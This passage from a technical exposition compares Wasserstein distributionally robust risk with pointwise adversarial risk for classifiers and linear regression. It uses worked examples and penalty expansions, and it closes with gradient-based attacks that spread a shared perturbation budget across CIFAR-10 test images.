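At order 1 the budget is 2, and the first eight points use 1.8 of it. Moving all of the point at distance 6 would take 0.6, so the remaining 0.2 moves a third of its mass. The worst-case error rate is therefore 0.8 + 0.1/3, or about 0.833.

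The dual formula confirms these values. At order 2 and radius 2, some trial prices give:

| Price λ | Value of the budget, 4λ | Average profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.708 | 0.788 |
| 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.560 | 0.720 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.410 | 0.810 |

Each total is an upper bound on the worst-case error rate, and the lowest equals it. The best multiplier is 0.04, or 1/5², the value at which the adversary's gain from moving the point at distance 5 equals the transport penalty. An extra 0.1 of budget would raise the worst-case error rate by 0.004. At order 1, the point at distance 6 determines the multiplier, which is 1/6.

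The same calculation at other radii gives three curves:

| Radius | Order ∞ (pointwise) | Order 2 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 31.3% | 45% |
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 72% | 83.3% |
| 3 | 60% | 88.3% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every point fails at radius 8 for order ∞, at 4 for order 2 and at 3.2 for order 1. The percentages in each row never fall from left to right, as the ordering of the risks by p requires.

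The pointwise curve is a step function that stays at 30% for every radius from 1 up to just below 2, then jumps to 50%. The finite-order curves have no jumps, because the adversary can use any small increase in budget to move a fraction of a point's mass. Between radius 1.99 and radius 2, the pointwise error rate rises by 20 percentage points and the order-2 error rate by less than 0.2. On a test set of thousands of pictures with well-spread distances, the steps are too small to notice.

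The order-2 curve is concave in the budget ρ² but not in the radius ρ. Up to a budget of 0.2, the error rate is 0.1 + ρ², which is convex in ρ. A plot of the robust risk against the radius can therefore make the error seem to grow at an increasing rate, even though each additional unit of budget adds the same amount of error or less.

The two kinds of risk also respond to different changes in the classifier. Suppose further training pushes the two points at distance 1 to distance 2. The pointwise error rate at radius 2 is still 50%, since it depends only on how many points lie within that radius. The order-2 error rate at radius 2 falls from 72% to 69.4%, because moving each of those points now uses four times as much of the budget, leaving less for the others. Pushing the farthest point from 8 to 80 changes none of the error rates at radius 2, because at every order the adversary runs out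 of budget or reach before it gets to that point.

For a neural network, the distances to error are hard to compute, so attacks on trained networks approximate both the distances and the allocation of the budget.

### The radius that matches a pointwise bound

The pointwise adversary at ε makes the classifier fail on exactly those inputs with d ≤ ε. A finite-order adversary can produce the same errors by moving each of these inputs just as far as necessary, at an average cost of d^p counted only where d ≤ ε. With precisely this budget, the greedy rule moves these inputs and no others. The radius at which the two error rates are equal is therefore

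$$\rho_p(\varepsilon)=\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[d^p\,\mathbf 1\{d\le\varepsilon\}\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

In the example with ε = 2, the inputs within reach have distances 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2. At order 1 the matching radius is (0 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2)/10 = 0.6. At order 2 it is the square root of (0 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 4)/10, which is 1.0. Other values are:

| Pointwise bound ε | Pointwise error rate | Matching radius, order 1 | Matching radius, order 2 | Matching radius, order 10 |
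|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 70% | 1.3 | 1.87 | 3.20 |
| 8 | 100% | 3.2 | 4.00 | 6.40 |

The finite-order risk therefore reaches every pointwise error rate, as its concavity already implied, and the formula gives the radius at which it reaches each one. Boundary points need no exception here, because ties count as errors.

The matching radius is smaller than ε because the pointwise adversary wastes most of its allowance. In the example it may move every point by 2, but it gains nothing from moving the point that is already wrong or the five that are too far from an error, and two others need to move only by 1. If s is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of an error, then

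$$\rho_p(\varepsilon)\ \le\ \varepsilon\, s^{1/p}.$$

The two radii are equal only if every input lies exactly ε from an error. For an accurate and fairly robust classifier, the matching Wasserstein radius is much smaller than ε. If the attack at ε causes new errors on 1% of the inputs, the matching radius is at most ε/100 at order 1 and at most ε/10 at order 2. Using a value of ε from the literature on pointwise attacks as a Wasserstein radius therefore tests such a classifier against a much stronger adversary. As the order rises, the matching radius increases towards the largest distance to error that does not exceed ε, which is ε in each row of the table.

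Blanchet and Murthy prove a result in the opposite direction, starting from the Wasserstein radius. If no single distance to error has positive probability, the robust error rate at radius ρ equals the reference probability that d is at most the cutoff λ^(−1/p), where λ is the optimal dual multiplier. The finite-order risk is then a pointwise risk at a larger bound. In the ten-point example, individual distances do have positive probability, so the match is only approximate. At order 2 and radius 2, the cutoff is 5, and the robust error rate of 72% lies between the pointwise rates of 70% just below 5 and 80% at 5.

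As a continuous example, suppose d is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The pointwise error rate at ε is ε/10, and the matching radius at order 1 is ε²/20, so the robust error rate at radius ρ is √(ρ/5). At ρ = 0.05 the robust error rate is 10%, while the pointwise error rate at ε = 0.05 is only 0.5%. The adversary reaches 10% by moving only the nearest tenth of the inputs, each by up to 1.

This result also applies outside machine learning. Suppose the reference distribution describes a company's possible loss, and we want the probability that the loss is at least a. At order 1, the worst-case probability over the ball is the reference probability that the loss is at least a − 1/λ, so one can keep the original model and only shift the threshold. If the cutoff has no closed formula, Blanchet and Murthy suggest drawing samples from the reference distribution and finding the distance at which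 the accumulated transport cost reaches the budget, as in the first table above.

### Which classifier has the lowest robust error rate

So far the classifier has been fixed. Ho-Nguyen and Wright also study which classifier in a given family has the lowest robust error rate on a training set, and their answer differs between small and larger radii.

For small radii, suppose the training set has n equally weighted points and the best classifiers in the family get k of them wrong. The margin of a classifier is the distance to error of its nearest correctly classified point. Let γ be the largest margin of any classifier that makes only k errors. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that if the budget is positive and ρ^p is below γ^p/n, the lowest possible robust error rate is

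$$\frac{k}{n}+\Big(\frac{\rho}{\gamma}\Big)^p,$$

and a classifier attains it if and only if it makes k errors and has margin γ. The greedy rule explains why. The budget is too small to move even one whole point of this classifier, so the adversary spends everything on the nearest one and gets a weight of ρ^p/γ^p misclassified. A classifier with one more training error already has an error rate of (k + 1)/n before anyone attacks it, which is higher.

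Let A be the classifier in the ten-point example, and let B be a classifier that also misclassifies one of the ten points but puts each of the other nine at distance exactly 2 from an error. The margin is 1 for A and 2 for B.

| Radius | A, order 2 | B, order 2 | A, pointwise | B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 12.3% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 35% | 30% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 62.2% | 66.3% | 30% | 10% |
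| 2 | 72% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

At radius 0.3 the order-2 risk is lower for B, which has the larger margin, while the pointwise risk is the same for both. Ho-Nguyen and Wright point out that minimizing the pointwise risk need not produce the largest margin, because when ε is below the largest possible margin, every classifier with the fewest errors and a margin above ε has the same, lowest pointwise risk. For perfectly separable data, they cite results showing that gradient descent on a convex approximation of the pointwise problem reaches a margin of ε, but needs more steps the closer ε is to the maximum. The solution to the distributional problem is the maximum-margin classifier for any positive radius below the threshold.

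However, the threshold is very low. With 10,000 training points, the theorem applies only when the radius is below γ/10,000 at order 1 or γ/100 at order 2. In that range the adversary adds less than 1/n, the weight of one training point, to the error rate, so the margin only breaks ties among classifiers that make the fewest training errors. The theorem describes the exact minimizer but does not give a way to find it. It also requires a finite data set, because for most continuous distributions some correctly classified inputs lie arbitrarily close to an error, which makes the margin zero.

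At larger radii, a single nearest point no longer decides the matter. Ho-Nguyen and Wright describe the best classifier using the conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages only the worst outcomes. Here the worst outcomes are the smallest distances to error. For a share α between 0 and 1, the conditional value-at-risk of d^p is the average of d^p over the α of the data with the smallest distances. Formally,

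$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(d^p)=\sup_{t>0}\Big\{t+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\min(0,\,d^p-t)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best t is the value of d^p at which the share α is reached, and the formula also holds when only part of a point's weight falls within the share.

Multiplying this average by α gives the total cost of pushing the nearest α of the data into error. The adversary can therefore raise the error rate above α only if its budget exceeds that cost:

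$$R_{\rho,p}(P)\le\alpha\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(d^p)\ge\rho^p.$$

Substituting t = 1/λ into the zero-one dual formula and multiplying by t turns the condition that some λ gives a total of at most α into the condition on the right. Xie proved this equivalence for discrete reference distributions, and Ho-Nguyen and Wright extended it to arbitrary ones.

Therefore, if the lowest robust error rate α that the family can achieve at radius ρ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the classifiers that achieve it are exactly those with the largest average of d^p over the fraction α of the data with the smallest d. For example, if the lowest robust error rate is 5%, the best classifier keeps the 5% of inputs closest to error as far from error as possible, on average. The value of α depends on the radius and the family, so it is not chosen in advance.

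Which of the two classifiers above is better depends on the radius and the order. At order 1 and α = 20%, the two nearest points have an average distance of 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so B is better. At the corresponding radius of 0.2, the robust error rate is 30% for A and 20% for B. At α = 80%, the eight nearest points have an average distance of 2.25 for A and 1.75 for B, so A is better. At the corresponding radius of 1.8, the robust error rate is 80% for A and 100% for B. A overtakes B at radius 1.1 for order 1, about 1.43 for order 2 and 2 for the pointwise risk. At radius 1.5, the order-2 risk is therefore lower for A and the pointwise risk is lower for B.

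As α approaches 1, the criterion approaches the average of d^p over all the data, which at order 1 is the mean distance to error. Ho-Nguyen and Wright note that researchers seldom train for this mean directly, and cite a result by Fawzi and colleagues that a lower error rate is associated with a lower mean distance. With a very large radius, a classifier can thus score better by pushing already safe inputs farther from error, even if this leaves the inputs closest to error worse off.

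## Linear models and small radii: average loss plus a penalty

For linear regression with squared loss, the order-2 risk and the pointwise risk both have closed formulas, each equal to the average loss plus a penalty that grows with the radius and the size of the model's weights. For other smooth losses, a similar approximation holds when the radius is small.

### Linear regression with squared loss

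A linear model predicts a number y from an input vector x as βᵀx, where β is a vector of weights. Its residual is r = βᵀx − y, and its squared loss is r². Labels stay fixed, so the adversary can only move x. Moving x by u changes the residual by βᵀu. The largest change that a move of length t can cause is t‖β‖*, where

$$\|\beta\|_*=\max_{\|v\|\le1}\beta^{\top}v$$

is the dual norm of the weights. If the ground norm is Euclidean, the dual norm is Euclidean too. If the ground norm is the maximum norm, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, because the adversary can move every coordinate by the full t in the direction that hurts.

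The worst move pushes the residual away from zero, so an input that moves a distance t has a loss of at most (|r| + t‖β‖*)². The pointwise adversary uses t = ρ for every input:

$$R^{\mathrm{adv}}_{\rho}(P)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[(|r|+\rho\|\beta\|_*)^2\big].$$

At order 2, the root mean square of the distances t may not exceed ρ. The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, so for any transport plan within the budget

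$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(|r|+t\|\beta\|_*)^2\big]}\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}+\|\beta\|_*\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[t^2]}\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}+\rho\|\beta\|_*.$$

Both inequalities become equalities when t is proportional to |r| and the adversary uses the whole budget. The order-2 risk is therefore

$$R_{\rho,2}(P)=\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[r^2]}+\rho\|\beta\|_*\Big)^2.$$

Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, credit this result to Blanchet, Kang and Murthy.

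Take two data points with residuals 1 and 7, and let ρ‖β‖* = 1. The average loss is (1 + 49)/2 = 25.

| Adversary | Residual 1 becomes | Residual 7 becomes | Mean squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7 | 25 |
| Pointwise (order ∞) | 2 | 8 | 34 |
| Order 4 | 1.68 | 8.16 | 34.7 |
| Order 2 | 1.2 | 8.4 | 36 |

The order-2 adversary moves the second point seven times as far as the first, because the same extra movement adds more to a large squared residual than to a small one. With zero-one loss, the adversary instead starts with the inputs closest to being misclassified.

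Expanding the squares gives the difference between the two risks:

$$R_{\rho,2}(P)-R^{\mathrm{adv}}_{\rho}(P)=2\rho\|\beta\|_*\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[r^2]}-\mathbb{E}_P|r|\Big).$$

In the example this is 2 × (5 − 4) = 2. The difference is zero if all residuals have the same size and grows as they become more unequal. For normally distributed residuals with mean zero, the root mean square is about 1.25 times the mean size, so the two penalties are close, and the radius that matches a pointwise bound is close to that bound. In the example, an order-2 radius of 0.83ε gives the same risk as the pointwise adversary at ε when ε‖β‖* = 1. With zero-one loss and an accurate classifier, the matching radius can be a tenth of ε or less.

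Stefansson and colleagues extend both formulas to every order from 2 to ∞. They prove that the robust risk is

$$R_{\rho,p}(P)=\sup_{t}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+t_i\|\beta\|_*\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^{\,p}\le\rho^p,\quad t_i\ge0.$$

If the adversary uses an amount ν = t^p of the budget on one data point, that point's loss becomes (|r| + ν^{1/p}‖β‖*)². For p ≥ 2 this is concave in ν, so moving the whole point one distance does at least as well as splitting its weight across different distances. The adversary therefore needs only one distance t_i for each data point.

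### Fitting a regression under the two risks

Minimising the order-2 risk over the weights is the same as minimising its square root, the root-mean-square residual plus ρ‖β‖*. With the maximum norm as ground norm, this is the square-root Lasso, a regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and often sets many of them to exactly zero. Minimising the pointwise risk over the weights gives adversarial linear regression. Stefansson and colleagues compare these two methods and those for the orders between them, and find that they share several properties.

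At large radii, the best model ignores the inputs and sets all weights to zero. This happens if and only if the radius is at least

$$\frac{\big\|\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i\big\|}{\big(\frac1n\sum_i|y_i|^q\big)^{1/q}},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

At order 2 the denominator is the root mean square of the labels, and at order ∞ it is their mean absolute value, which is never larger. For labels 1 and 7 the two denominators are 5 and 4, so the pointwise method gives a nonzero model up to a radius 25% larger than the order-2 method does.

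Suppose the model has more weights than there are data points and can fit the data exactly. If the radius is positive but below a threshold, the best model is the exact fit with the smallest ‖β‖*. The threshold is the same for all orders above 2 and is usually higher at order 2. An exact fit has zero residuals, so its training risk is ρ²‖β‖*² whichever order from 2 to ∞ the adversary uses.

The paper also bounds the prediction error, which is the mean squared difference between the predictions of the fitted and true models at the training inputs. It assumes that the labels come from a true linear model plus noise. With normally distributed noise, bounded inputs and a radius proportional to 1/√n (up to a factor that depends on the number of weights), this error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. With the maximum norm, few nonzero true weights and inputs that are not too strongly correlated,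 it shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The same radius works for every order from 2 to ∞, and choosing it doesn't require an estimate of the noise level.

In simulations at orders 2, 3, 6 and ∞, the error followed the predicted rates. The bounds are only upper bounds, and Stefansson and colleagues leave open whether the order makes a large difference to the error in some problems.

### The first-order penalty for smooth losses

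For most losses the robust risk has no closed formula, but its rate of increase at ρ = 0 does. For a fixed model, Bartl and colleagues prove that

$$R_{\rho,p}(P)=R(P)+\rho\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[\|\nabla_x\ell(x,y)\|_*^{\,q}\big]\Big)^{1/q}+o(\rho),\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where ∇ₓℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and o(ρ) is an error that becomes negligible relative to ρ as ρ shrinks. The theorem applies to orders strictly between 1 and ∞. The gradient must be continuous and may grow no faster than the distance from the origin to the power p − 1.

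Write g for the dual norm of the gradient at an input. A short move of length t can raise the loss there by about gt. The adversary therefore maximises the mean of gt, while the mean of t^p may not exceed ρ^p. By Hölder's inequality, which bounds the mean of a product, the maximum is ρ(𝔼[g^q])^{1/q}. The adversary reaches it by moving each input in its worst direction by

$$t=\rho\,\frac{g^{\,q-1}}{(\mathbb{E}[g^q])^{1/p}}.$$

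The order p determines how strongly each input's movement depends on its gradient. At order 2, q = 2, so inputs move in proportion to their gradient norm and the penalty is the root mean square of the gradient norms. As p rises, q falls towards 1 and the distances become more equal, until at order ∞ every input moves by ρ and the penalty is the mean gradient norm. As p falls towards 1, q grows without limit and the adversary uses more of its budget on the inputs where the loss is steepest.

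*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) states a version that includes order ∞. In that case, the highest loss within a small distance ρ of an input is about its current loss plus ρg, so averaging over all inputs gives the average loss plus the penalty.

In the regression example, the gradient of the squared loss has dual norm 2|r|‖β‖*. With ρ‖β‖* = 1, the products ρg are 2 and 14. Their mean is 8 and their root mean square is 10, so the approximate risks are 33 and 35, against exact values of 34 and 36. The error in both cases is (ρ‖β‖*)², which is small or large depending on the radius:

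| ρ‖β‖* | Pointwise, exact | Pointwise, approximate | Order 2, exact | Order 2, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.81 | 25.80 | 26.01 | 26.00 |
| 1 | 34 | 33 | 36 | 35 |
| 10 | 205 | 105 | 225 | 125 |

The expansion also shows that the choice of order matters most when only a small share of inputs have large gradients. Suppose a share s of the inputs have gradient norm G and the rest have gradient zero, which can be roughly true when a classifier is confident and correct on most inputs. The penalty is ρsG at order ∞ and ρs^{1/q}G at order p. To match the pointwise penalty at ε, the order-p radius must be εs^{1/p}, the same expression that bounds the matching radius for zero-one loss.

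The Wasserstein penalty depends only on how steeply the loss rises around each input. For a Kullback-Leibler ball, as Bartl and colleagues note, Lam proved that the first-order penalty is instead proportional to the standard deviation of the loss over the data. This penalty is zero if every input has the same loss, however steeply the loss rises around each input.

The theorem of Bartl and colleagues also applies when the model is chosen to minimise the robust risk. To first order in ρ, the lowest robust risk equals the robust risk of the model with the lowest average loss, or of the one with the smallest penalty if several models tie. The weights that minimise the robust risk do change with ρ, and a second theorem gives the direction of that change. For order-2 regression with uncorrelated inputs of mean square 1, a Euclidean ground norm shortens the weight vector by ρ times the root-mean-square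 residual without rotating it. The maximum norm moves each nonzero weight towards zero by the same amount, which is 0.05 when the average loss is 25 and ρ is 0.01. On 2,000 simulated observations with ten weights, this approximation closely matched the exact square-root Lasso solution.

The next term, proportional to ρ², indicates how quickly the approximation worsens. For orders above 2, Bartl and colleagues bound it using the curvature of the loss at the data. In the example at order 4, the average loss, first-order penalty and curvature bound add up to 34.8, and the exact risk is 34.7. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) gives the exact second-order term. The theorem requires a reference distribution in which no single point has positive probability, and for an ordinary expected loss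 it holds when the loss is strongly concave in the input. It therefore doesn't apply to squared loss on a finite data set.

### Order 1 and the Lipschitz bound

The expansion can fail at order 1. Bartl and colleagues give an example in which all the data are at 0, inputs range from −1 to 1, and the loss is x². The gradient at 0 is zero, so the formula gives no first-order increase. But the adversary can move a share ρ of the data to 1, which uses the whole radius, and the risk becomes ρ. At order 1, long moves use no more of the radius per unit of distance than short ones, so the loss far from the data affects the risk even at tiny radii.

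The gradient must therefore give way to a quantity that takes distant positions into account. Mehrabi and colleagues use a definition by Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, which for a finite data set and fixed labels is

$$V=\max_{(x,y)\ \text{in the data}}\ \sup_{x'\ne x}\ \frac{\max\big(0,\ \ell(x',y)-\ell(x,y)\big)}{\|x'-x\|}.$$

This is the steepest average rise in loss from any data point to any other position. In the example V = 1, which is the correct rate. No move can gain more than V per unit of distance, which tightens the earlier bound for losses with a bounded slope:

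$$R_{\rho,1}(P)\le R(P)+\rho V\le R(P)+\rho L,$$

where L, the steepest slope of the loss anywhere in the input space, is its Lipschitz constant.

The bound R(P) + ρL is exact at every radius if, along some direction, the average rate at which the loss rises approaches L as the distance goes to infinity. The adversary then moves a tiny share ρ/t of the data a very large distance t and gains almost ρL. Mehrabi and colleagues report a similar condition, that the loss has a bounded slope that converges at infinity. If the steepest rise, at rate V, instead leads from one of n data points to a position a finite distance t away, the risk is exactly R(P) + ρV up to the radius t/n. At that radius the adversary has moved the whole data point, and any further increase comes from moves that are no steeper.

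For example, the absolute loss |βᵀx − y| has L = ‖β‖* and can rise at this rate from every input, so its robust risk is the mean absolute residual plus ρ‖β‖* at every order. With residuals 1 and 7 and ρ‖β‖* = 1, the robust risk is 4 + 1 = 5.

The slope of the logistic loss log(1 + e^{−yβᵀx}), for labels y = ±1, approaches ‖β‖* only for badly misclassified inputs. Suppose there is a single input on the decision boundary, where the loss is 0.69, and ρ‖β‖* = 1. The pointwise risk is log(1 + e), or about 1.31, and the order-1 risk is 1.69. The adversary can approach the order-1 value but not reach it, by moving a shrinking amount of probability mass farther and farther away. Pixel values between 0 and 1 limit how far the mass can move, so the bound is usually too high for images.

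### Zero-one loss and the density near the boundary

The gradient of the zero-one loss is zero everywhere except at the decision boundary, where it doesn't exist, so the expansion would give no penalty. Yang and Gao (2022) instead relate the increase in the robust risk to the density of the data near the boundary.

The rate follows from the transport budget. Let κ be the probability density of the distance to error just above zero, so that about κt of the data are correctly classified and within a small distance t of an error. Pushing all of these inputs into error uses a budget of κt^{p+1}/(p + 1). Setting this equal to ρ^p and solving for t gives the increase in the error rate:

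$$\kappa t\approx (p+1)^{1/(p+1)}\,(\kappa\rho)^{p/(p+1)}.$$

At order 1 the increase is proportional to √ρ, at order 2 to ρ^{2/3}, and as p tends to ∞ it approaches κρ, which is the pointwise increase. The smaller the radius, the larger the finite-order increase is relative to the pointwise one. In the earlier example with distances to error spread evenly between 0 and 10, κ is 0.1. At a radius of 0.05, the increase at order 2 lies between the two values given there:

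| Order | Increase in the error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 4.2% |
| ∞ | 0.5% |

The zero-one penalty has a different meaning from the penalty in regression. Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier doubles the gradient of its scores but does not move its decision boundary, so the distance each point must move to be misclassified stays the same. The zero-one penalty is lower when the boundary lies where there are few data points.

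A finite test set has no density, so at very small radii its error rate rises by (ρ/γ)^p, where γ is the margin, as in the theorem of Ho-Nguyen and Wright. For orders p > 1, this increase has zero slope at ρ = 0. The density formula starts to apply only when the adversary can push many points across the boundary. For 10,000 test images, the error rate must rise by well over 0.01 percentage points, the share of a single image.

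### Trade-offs between average loss and robust risk

If the robust risk equals the average loss plus a penalty, the model with the lowest average loss may not have the lowest robust risk. Mehrabi and colleagues study how far the two goals conflict, assuming unlimited data and an adversary of order 2. For a fixed radius, they look for models whose average loss can't be lowered without raising the robust risk. They trace out these models by minimising

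$$\lambda R(P)+R_{\rho,2}(P)$$

for different weights λ. A large λ gives the model with the lowest average loss, and λ = 0 gives the one with the lowest robust risk. Changing λ moves along the curve. Changing the radius replaces the curve with another one, since the radius is part of the definition of the robust risk.

The first setting is linear regression with squared loss and a Euclidean ground norm. The models on the curve have the form of ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks weights by penalising their squares, except that large radii can lead to a model with all weights zero. If the inputs are uncorrelated with mean square 1, every model on the curve is the true weight vector multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. For noise of variance 1 and a true weight vector of length 1, their formulas give these end points:

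| Radius | Lowest average loss: average loss, robust risk | Lowest robust risk: average loss, robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1, 1.44 | 1.04, 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 1, 2.25 | 1.33, 1.87 |
| 1 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

At radius 0.2, the two ends of the curve are close together. At radius 1, the model with the lowest robust risk has all weights zero, so moving the inputs does not affect it, but its average loss is twice as high. The curve also lengthens with the radius in the plots by Mehrabi and colleagues for ten input dimensions. Correlation between the inputs shifts the curve too, and as it rises, both risks of the most robust model first increase and then decrease.

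In the second setting, a linear classifier separates two classes whose inputs are normally distributed around μ and −μ, with zero-one loss. If the ground norm is Euclidean and the coordinates are independent with variance 1, the curve shrinks to a single point, because the classifier whose weights point along μ has the lowest error rate and the lowest robust error rate at every radius. For every linear classifier through the origin, an input's signed distance to the boundary is normally distributed with variance 1, and only the mean depends on the classifier. The direction μ gives the highest mean, so it shifts the whole distribution of distances away from error, which reduces robust error for a Wasserstein distance of any order.

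With the maximum norm, the distance to error also depends on the sum of the absolute weights, and a trade-off appears. As in regression, the range of models on the curve widens as the radius increases.

The claim that this method finds the whole curve is weaker for classification. Mehrabi and colleagues justify it by saying that the zero-one loss is convex in the weights, but a loss that jumps between 0 and 1 can't be convex. Minimising the weighted sum still gives models on the curve, but it may miss some. The result that the Euclidean trade-off vanishes doesn't depend on convexity.

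The third setting is a two-layer neural network with random, fixed first-layer weights, trained to learn a random quadratic function of ten variables from noisy labels. No closed formula exists for the robust risk, so Mehrabi and colleagues replace it with the first-order expansion, which they estimate from 500,000 samples. As they increase the network's width from 250 to 1,000 units, both risks fall, but the curve doesn't get shorter. These results apply only to small radii because the expansion omits higher-order terms.

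### Where the penalty picture fails

The expansion describes the limit as ρ tends to zero. It doesn't give a radius up to which the approximation is good, and in general it isn't a bound. When the loss is a convex function of the input, as in linear regression, it lies above its tangents, so the first-order value never exceeds the true risk. With a bounded loss, the first-order term keeps growing in proportion to ρ, while the true risk levels off at the largest loss any input can have.

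Even at small radii, the expansion needs extra conditions when the loss is not smooth. Bartl and colleagues allow kinks if the reference distribution has a density, because kinks then have probability zero under reasonable conditions. This rule fails for losses with jumps, such as the zero-one loss, and a finite test set has no density. If no test point lies on a kink and the loss has a bounded slope, the expansion still holds at finite orders above 1. But the gradient describes the loss only as far as the next kink, and a deep ReLU network usually has many kinks close to any image.

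Bartl and colleagues propose the gradient penalty as a measure of a network's robustness that doesn't depend on its architecture or on a particular attack. It takes little compute, but it can be zero for a network with serious weaknesses. Suppose the loss is constant within 0.05 of every test image and then rises with slope 100. The penalty is zero, as it would be if the loss were constant everywhere, yet the pointwise risk at ε = 0.1 is 5 above the average loss.

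It is hard to check whether real networks behave like this. Bai and colleagues, who build their attacks on the expansion, plot the approximate risk of two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, for radii up to 10/255 in the maximum norm at order ∞ and up to 10/16 in the Euclidean norm at order 2. They say they can't compute the exact risk for networks of this kind, so the approximation can only be compared with the loss that an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the true risk. Even if the two agree closely, the loss could be higher elsewhere in the ball, where neither the gradient nor the attack detects it.

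## Attacks on trained image classifiers under a shared budget

We cannot compute a deep network's exact distances to error, so we have to estimate a trained classifier's robust error rate by attacking it. An attack alters the test images while keeping the altered set inside the Wasserstein ball. Because this set is one of the distributions in the ball, the network's error rate on it is a lower bound on the robust risk, and its accuracy on the set is an upper bound on the Wasserstein robust accuracy. A better attack lowers this upper bound.

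The experimenter chooses the order p, the radius and the ground norm. At p = ∞, the attack is an ordinary pointwise attack, for which many methods exist. At finite p, the attack must also distribute the shared budget among the images.

### A gradient attack for any order

Bai and colleagues believe that their 2023 attack was the first of this kind. Earlier papers used distributional adversaries to motivate their training methods but tested the trained networks with pointwise attacks.

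The attack comes from the first-order expansion, which also gives the distance that each image should move. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image x_t. One step of the attack is

$$x_{t+1}=\operatorname{proj}_\rho\Big(x_t+\alpha\Big(\frac{\|g\|_*}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1}h(g)\Big),\qquad \Upsilon=\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|_*^{\,q}\big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

Here α is a step size and h(g) is the move of length 1 that raises the loss fastest. At order ∞ the exponent q − 1 is 0 and every image moves equally far. If the ground norm is also the maximum norm, h(g) is the sign of each coordinate of the gradient, so each step raises or lowers every pixel value by α. Taking one step gives the fast gradient sign method, and taking many steps with a projection after each gives projected gradient descent. These are the two best-known pointwise attacks.

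The projection brings the altered test set back into the ball. At finite order, it computes the overall distance moved and shrinks all displacements by the same factor. The exact distance requires an optimal matching between the original and altered images, which takes a lot of computation, so Bai and colleagues pair each image with its own altered version. The distance under this pairing is never less than the exact distance, so the attack stays within its budget.

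### Why the loss must ignore images that are already wrong

Under a shared budget, pushing a misclassified image further into error uses up movement that could have gone to other images. This does no harm to the attack under a pointwise bound, where one image's allowance cannot go to another. Cross-entropy makes this waste more likely because its gradient tends to be large where the network is confidently wrong and close to zero where it is confidently right.

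Bai and colleagues start from the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss common in pointwise attacks. If z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ z₍₃₎ are the network's three highest class scores, the loss of a correctly classified image is

$$-\frac{z_{(1)}-z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

which rises to 0 as the image approaches the decision boundary. For misclassified images the original loss is positive and can keep rising. The rectified version sets it to 0, so the gradient vanishes and the image stops using the budget.

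They tested these losses on networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist pointwise attacks, with the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. For order ∞ they used AutoAttack, a standard combination of four pointwise attacks. The radius was 8/255 in the maximum norm, a change of up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in each colour value, or 1/2 in the Euclidean norm. The mean accuracies were:

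| Attack | Order | Maximum norm, 8/255 | Euclidean norm, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | ∞ | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Gradient attack, cross-entropy | 2 | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| Gradient attack, DLR | 2 | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| Gradient attack, rectified DLR | 2 | 45.46% | 61.69% |

True accuracy at order 2 cannot be higher than true accuracy at order ∞, so the values of 61.32%, 79.00% and 78.69% mean only that those attacks used their budget poorly. With the rectified loss, order 2 lowers mean accuracy by a further 12 points in the maximum norm and 14 in the Euclidean norm.

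Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2026) address the same waste in *Machine learning adversarial attacks using partial sinkhorn optimization*, for a Wasserstein budget of order 1. They add an entropic term, which favours plans that spread mass over several destinations. The resulting objective penalizes attacks that mainly raise the loss of images the network already misclassifies.

### What the gradient attack misses

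Bai and colleagues also list results for single networks. One of them is a ResNet-18, a small standard architecture, with these accuracies in the maximum norm:

| Radius | Order ∞ | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.59% | 84.59% |
| 2/255 | 79.25% | 73.87% |
| 4/255 | 72.74% | 64.73% |
| 8/255 | 55.54% | 46.58% |

At 2/255, the order-2 attack removes 10.7 points of accuracy, twice as many as the pointwise attack. At 8/255, it removes 38.0 points, about 1.3 times as many. As the density formula for zero-one loss predicts, the finite-order increase is relatively larger at small radii.

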